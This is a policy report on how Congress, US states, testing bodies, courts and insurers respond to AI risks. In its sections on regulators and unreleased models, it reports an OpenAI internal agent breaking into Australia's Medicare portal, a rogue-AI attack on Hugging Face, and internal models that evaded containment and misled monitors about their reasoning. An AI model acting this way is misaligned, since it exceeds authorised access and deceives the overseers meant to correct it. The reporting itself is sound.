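The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of the victim's complaint. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic one, first introduced it in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it in May. The criminal ban took effect at once, 11 months after the bill was first introduced. Platforms had another year to set up a complaints process, so the removal duty took effect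 after 23 months. Some civil liberties groups warned that people could abuse the Act to get lawful material taken down, but hardly anyone in Congress opposed it.

### What the states passed

California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models first. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire independent auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency.

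SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, follows that approach. It defines frontier models by the compute used to train them and requires their large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and to protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a shutdown mechanism. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers and sets up a state office to oversee them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

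Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators passed it in four weeks and then spent two years reconsidering it. In August 2025 they postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law based on notices, explanations and human review.

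| State bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | In force | Months from introduction to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Due January 2027 | 22 |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | Signed, May 2024 | Replacement due January 2027 | 33 |

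The twelve-month figure for SB 53 somewhat understates how long California took, because its legislators had already spent most of 2024 arguing over SB 1047. Measured from that first bill, the process took 23 months. As in the EU, rules for the many companies that use AI were delayed, while rules for a few model developers mostly were not.

### Attempts to override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters say that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In September Cruz proposed a "light-touch" framework, partly to prevent burdensome state rules, according to Roll Call (2025). Republican leaders then failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In response,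 Trump ordered the Justice Department in December to challenge state AI laws in court, though his executive order could not itself repeal them.

The most detailed attempt so far is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its terms. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, including how they protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The revenue threshold and the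 figures in that definition match those in California's SB 53, so the state law in effect served as a model for part of the federal draft.

In return, the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models, but not how people use AI. The ban would expire after three years. Development and use are hard to separate. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on summaries of training data, which clearly concerns development, but also part of another on watermarks, which people encounter when they use a product. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would enforce the federal standards instead.

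Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum into a maximum. Three years is a long time for states to be unable to add rules when AI capabilities are growing so quickly. On the other side, Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress told NPR (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026) that state laws were already creating a muddled national standard by default, and complained that hardly anyone in Washington was putting effort into writing a federal one.

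### The Senate talks and rival bills

In September 2026, warnings from the heads of AI companies seemed to make Congress treat AI more urgently. The most promising effort was a draft Senate bill by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Cruz and Klobuchar. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests, and they had not published a text.

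The talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill. A committee could therefore vote on it only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

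Several other bills were competing for attention:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI testing bill | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| House "kill switch" bill | Representatives Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use |
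| Senate "kill switch" bill | Senator Kennedy (R) | Require a shutdown mechanism that companies control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Sanders (I) and Representative Casar (D) | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development |

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no safety bill had enough support to advance. According to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), Kennedy thought only a very narrow bill had a chance before the elections. The Sanders–Casar bill is the most sweeping, and the magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI systems already in use. None of these proposals had become law by early December, nor had the Great American AI Act or the Senate draft.

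The AI measure then closest to passing concerned chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The bills would not require American developers to make any model safer. Congress had not yet voted on the package, although it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

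### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were preparing many AI bills. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

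Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats would need Republican votes to carry out these plans. A letter of 19 November from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, says the party could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and overriding a veto would take 67. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

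Investigations are easier than passing laws, because a majority can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries lawmakers have already announced, including one into Nvidia. Subpoenas for AI companies' records could shorten the recognition lag even if no new law passes.

### Slowness and disagreement

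Some of the delay occurs because legislators broadly agree on what to do but cannot get it done, and the rest because they disagree about what to do or whether to do anything. More staff and time can help legislators act where they agree, but a legislator who thinks a law would be harmful will still oppose it.

In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the advantage. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for immediate action by Congress. Trump called the industry's warnings a "hoax" and said the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Each party is also divided. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules, while some Democrats opposed Trahan's bill because of its preemption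 clause.

Part of the delay was tactical. NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber of Congress in January. A party that thinks it can soon get a better bill has reason to reject a compromise, even if it believes the matter is urgent.

There is also evidence that Congress is unable to act. When the warnings came, most members were about to leave Washington until after the election, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the tight timetable. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said in remarks published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min that he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place. Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI to help the Senate keep up, which would add expertise and attention but not the votes needed to pass legislation.

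The Take It Down Act took about 11 months, which is roughly how long Congress needs when its members agree. It was a short bill on a narrow subject, so a frontier safety law would probably take longer. But procedure is probably not the main reason Congress has gone four years without such a law, because the two parties' leaders disagree about whether one should exist. Child safety is better evidence for the view that Congress is unable to act. Politicians and campaigners on both sides support it, yet the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to restrict AI companions for children, was still only a proposal 11 months after he introduced it in October 2025.

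Congress's rules also allow disagreement to delay legislation. Fifty-six senators could agree on a safety bill and still fail to pass it, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Whether that counts as incapacity depends partly on the definition, but it differs from a shortage of time, because the filibuster and the veto exist to stop a majority from acting alone.

### Should Congress wait?

*How Not to Embarrass the Future*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, argues for legislative patience. Legislating too soon risks writing early assumptions into a statute that is hard to repeal. In the best American example, Colorado's legislators wrote detailed duties in four weeks, and companies then spent two years preparing for rules that never applied. A federal rule that turned out badly would apply in all fifty states at once. Waiting also lets legislators see which harms existing law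 already covers.

Opponents of waiting point to harms that later laws can't undo. Hickenlooper warned of consequences "both profound and irreversible" and said every day without action brought them closer. Waiting also leaves decisions to AI companies. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but developers can refuse to take part. Supporters of delay have to assume that Congress will know more later, but voluntary reviews may not provide the information it lacks.

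The case for waiting is therefore fairly persuasive against detailed duties on thousands of companies, because the costs of those duties are hard to foresee. It is weak against disclosure laws such as SB 53, which cost a few large developers relatively little, are easy to amend, and produce evidence that legislators could use to write better rules. It also doesn't support preemption. If the states are free to legislate, Congress can see what happens in California and New York before it decides. It will have much less to learn from if it blocks state laws for three years and passes only weak rules of its own.

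## How do regulators find out what new models can do?

Governments learn most of what they know about a new AI model from the company that built it. Official testing bodies can examine models themselves, but in Britain and the United States they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. How long regulators take to recognize a problem therefore depends largely on how soon the company notices it and whom it tells. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, but the company did not email the agency that ran the site until nearly twelve weeks later.

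### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, is the best funded of the main testing bodies. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. It tests how well models can hack or help with biological weapons, and how easily users can get past the models' safeguards. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with developers, some of whom let it test models before release.

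The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with much less money. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. In August of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, as are the federal reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers that the other two lack. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though its evaluation unit is much smaller. Developers must notify the office within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's computing threshold, so it may hear early that a large model is coming. But it finds out what the model can do much later, because companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI don't have to give the office a safety report until the model goes on the market. Despite its legal powers,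 the office therefore has a weaker claim to early access than AISI has through its voluntary agreements.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. All the deadlines below run from when the developer learns of the incident.

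| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
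| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines are short, but California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

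Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked for amendments to expand the laws' safeguards. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed officials to consider a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones. The officials published their advice two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and use, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

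California had a proposed fix in November, about four months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. That is a short time to recognize a legislative mistake. But the proposals are only recommendations, and the definition in force in early December was still the one that had failed to cover the Hugging Face attack.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

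| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

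OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until a daily check. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. But 83 of the 92 days had passed before the government received any message. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

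The damage seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent read non-public as well as public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records or kept its access. The government was less sure that the problem ended there. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

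A reporting deadline would have helped with only part of this delay. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the actual email. The EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have required one by 17 August. But SB 53 probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt, and the EU Act's exemption for research may have excluded the incident too. Any report would also have gone to officials in California or the EU, and the Australian government would have depended on them to pass it on.

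A deadline of this kind could not have shortened the first 54 days, because it is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To catch such a breach within hours, a company has to monitor its agents while they work, including during tests, so lawmakers who want prompt reports may have to require that monitoring too.

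### How a compute threshold ages

Before any of these duties apply, the law has to identify the models it covers. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its most capable class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10^26.

A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both figures for its V3 model of December 2024. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the calculation gives

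6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3 with comparatively little extra training. R1 rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. Its total training compute was roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

In December 2026, Anthropic showed that the problem extends to leading American models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many were far below that figure, including some that had advanced the frontier, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

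California cannot bring these models back within the law by counting training computation more fully, because SB 53 already includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) that follow the original training run. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes this later training too. The EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. Its lower threshold probably covers many of the Claude models that California's does not, but a model far enough below 10^26 could fall below both thresholds.

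Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the 10^26 threshold. In a reply to the post, forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and the stronger Fable and Mythos models were above it. If he is right, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer under California's SB 53 because it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But it would not have to publish the law's transparency report for those Opus models or report incidents involving them. A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable the models were.

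The threshold will miss more as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that advances in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. After about 25 months, the training compute would fall below the EU's threshold as well. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

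A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold still covers models of that size, though they are now far behind the best. The Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without a full revision of the Act. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its threshold.

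AI companies have been looking for a better measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient training method lowers the loss, so it would reflect improvements that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more of their training there. Regulators who want to know whether a model can hack a hospital will probably have to test for that, which again requires access to the model.

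### Models that only the developers have seen

Much of the danger now arises before a model is released, when outsiders have the least access to it. Unreleased models were responsible for both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that were hard to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it.

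Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the latest scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A regulator who tests only released models would therefore underestimate what Anthropic's models can already do. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, as some of their staff have suggested, that regulator might never see them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

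SB 53 partly addresses this problem. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is a real advance on rules that start at release, but models would still improve by about 44% between summaries on the hacking measure that doubles every 5.7 months. The summaries also cover the companies' own assessments, and SB 53 gives the state no right to run its own tests.

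Better access does not always give the public better information. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. An official who read the assessment would learn METR's conclusions but could check only part of the reasoning behind them.

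Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. This would be much better than a quarterly summary, but the access is voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it.

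### What the testers have learned

Regulators have learned a lot where companies cooperated. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, faster than any legislature could have responded, because government testers had the skill to find them and were in direct contact with the people who could repair them.

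AISI has also tracked how safeguards change. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Governments lacked this kind of measurement in 2022. Officials can now see that safeguards can improve quickly and still be unreliable, because a determined attacker can spend that long.

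*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The bargain works only if those checks happen. Independent organisations will do some of the checking, and California has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for them.

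Checking also requires people who understand the models, and governments must compete with the companies they oversee to hire these people. One of Ziosi's co-authors now works at the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. Another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

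## Do courts and insurers respond sooner than legislatures?

American courts have dealt with some harms from generative AI sooner than Congress has, mainly where an identifiable person had already suffered a loss that existing law recognised. Insurers were slower than courts. They had no standard policy wording on generative AI until July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and they have used it mostly to refuse cover. Both courts and insurers can make harm expensive for a company without new legislation.

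### How a lawsuit changes conduct

A court can respond to a new technology without a new statute. Someone who has suffered harm sues a company, which usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether an existing doctrine, such as negligence or copyright infringement, would provide a remedy. If it would, each side must hand over relevant evidence. If nobody disputes the key facts on an issue, the judge can then decide it without a trial, by summary judgment. The remaining issues go to trial unless the parties settle, as they usually do.

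Companies can change what they do at any of these stages. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls about a month later, before any judge had ruled.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how existing law applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. She sued in October 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. Product liability law predates chatbots, and it did not require Garcia to show that the company had broken any rule about AI.

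In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, since that same month California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots and senators introduced the GUARD Act. The California law took effect in January 2026, 11 months after it was introduced, so the legislature moved about as fast as the court. But the legislature started later, after the lawsuit had made the death widely known. The law also lets people sue over violations, which gives courts another basis for holding companies liable.

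In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, as did Google, which had licensed the company's technology and which Garcia had also sued. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits, so litigation may not have been the only cause. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reported a planned sale of some assets to Disney. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which the court still had to approve. The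 company said the service would keep running and the buyer would not receive minors' accounts or data.

Bankruptcy weakens the threat of a lawsuit against a company. It pauses most claims, and people with unpaid claims have to share the company's remaining assets with its other creditors. A start-up with few assets therefore has less to fear from a very large claim than a rich company does.

### Copyright

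In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. Ten months later, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an American defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he found that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In July 2025 he let the authors sue on behalf of other owners of the pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to settle within six weeks.

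The size of the possible award helps explain the hurry. US law lets a court award at least $750 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,000 books the settlement eventually covered, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by the time a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November.

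The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but the company can keep selling Claude. The settlement also gives other developers a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them. Alsup's ruling came 31 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the EU's duty on model developers to adopt a copyright policy took effect 32 months after it. The court acted about as soon as the EU and well before Congress, which has passed nothing on the subject. However, Anthropic had begun downloading pirated books in 2021, so some authors waited more than five years for their money.

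*New York Times v. OpenAI* has taken much longer. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and other publishers' cases have since joined its own. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. In their October brief, they argue that neither training on articles nor retrieving them to answer a user's question is fair use (PayAuthors, 2026, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*). The federal government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

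Disputes over evidence have added to the delay. In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and hidden for two years that it had tools for finding their articles in its training data (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). But courts can also obtain evidence that few regulators see. The court made OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to demand anything from a developer. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found only 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in those conversations.

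| Case | Filed | Result | Months from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Product claims allowed, May 2025 | 7 |
| | | Settlement agreed, January 2026 | 15 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Fair use ruling, June 2025 | 10 |
| | | Settlement approved, July 2026 | 23 |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | December 2023 | Main claims survive, March 2025 | 15 |
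| | | No fair use ruling by November 2026 | 35 |
| States' claims against Meta | October 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | 34 |

### The limits of going to court

These cases all began after the harm, and each needed a plaintiff who knew about it and could trace it to a company. Garcia had her son's messages, and the writers could look for their books in lists of pirated titles. A bank customer who has lost savings to a thief using a cloned voice usually can't tell which software made the voice, let alone sue the thief. AI-written lawsuits may also add to the courts' workload and slow all cases.

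Even a clear ruling changes the law slowly. A federal trial judge's decision binds the parties but not other judges, and a settlement sets no precedent. Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case but for different reasons. Chhabria thought that authors could often defeat a fair use defence by showing that AI-generated books would flood the market and reduce sales of their own. Alsup had rejected that argument. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling. In New York, OpenAI cites several briefs opposing Chhabria's theory. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, developers still don't know for certain whether they may train on copyrighted text without permission.

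### Eight states and a request to stop

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main claim as deception. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

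The suits also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa's attorney general sued about three months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. California's frontier law did not cover the breach, and the EU's AI Act may not either, but an older law will apply to OpenAI's conduct if the judge accepts Iowa's claim.

Any result is probably years away. The eight states borrowed their approach from the case against Meta, which 42 attorneys general began in 2023 and which produced $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). If the OpenAI cases take 34 months, as the Meta case did, they will end in August 2029. Florida also sued in June, so nine state courts are now considering similar claims and may reach different conclusions. Deception claims are also limited, because a company can partly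 answer them by making fewer promises about safety without making the product safer.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to act before the worst harm from AI happens. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and that they cite the companies' own warnings as evidence. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the allegedly unlawful practices. By 13 November, no company had filed a response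 and no judge had ruled.

The law lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, so it could in principle prevent harm as well as compensate for it. But since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that the practice caused them to lose money or property. A nonprofit can sometimes count the resources it has spent responding to a threat as such a loss, but it is hard to show that a possible future catastrophe has already caused one. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry while Congress is still debating whether to do so. A suit could still produce useful evidence if it survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents.

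### How insurance can govern

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them, which is why boiler insurers employed inspectors. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, require precautions as a condition of cover, inspect a customer's operations, or refuse to cover a particular danger.

Suppose a company's AI agent handles refunds and has a 1-in-50 chance each year of making a mistake that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $140,000 to cover that and its own costs. An audit shows that better controls would halve the risk, so the insurer offers to halve the premium if the company adopts them. This would save the company $70,000 a year, so the controls pay for themselves if they cost less than that. No legislature has to decide what the controls should be, and the insurer can change its requirements at the next renewal.

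The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, is trying to build this kind of market. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI products that pass its audit could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. The audit standard, AIUC-1, covers failures such as false answers and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. According to LRQA, a company that sells these audits, certified products must undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. An outside party runs these tests, which are as frequent as the summaries of internal risk that large developers normally send California.

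Early adopters of AIUC-1 certification include UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports ElevenLabs' statement that certification allowed leading insurers to cover its voice agents. ElevenLabs' customers run more than three million of these agents. The policies are too new to show whether certified agents lead to fewer claims. All three companies sell products for business use, so their audits reveal little about whether a frontier model could help someone attack a hospital.

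### The spread of exclusions

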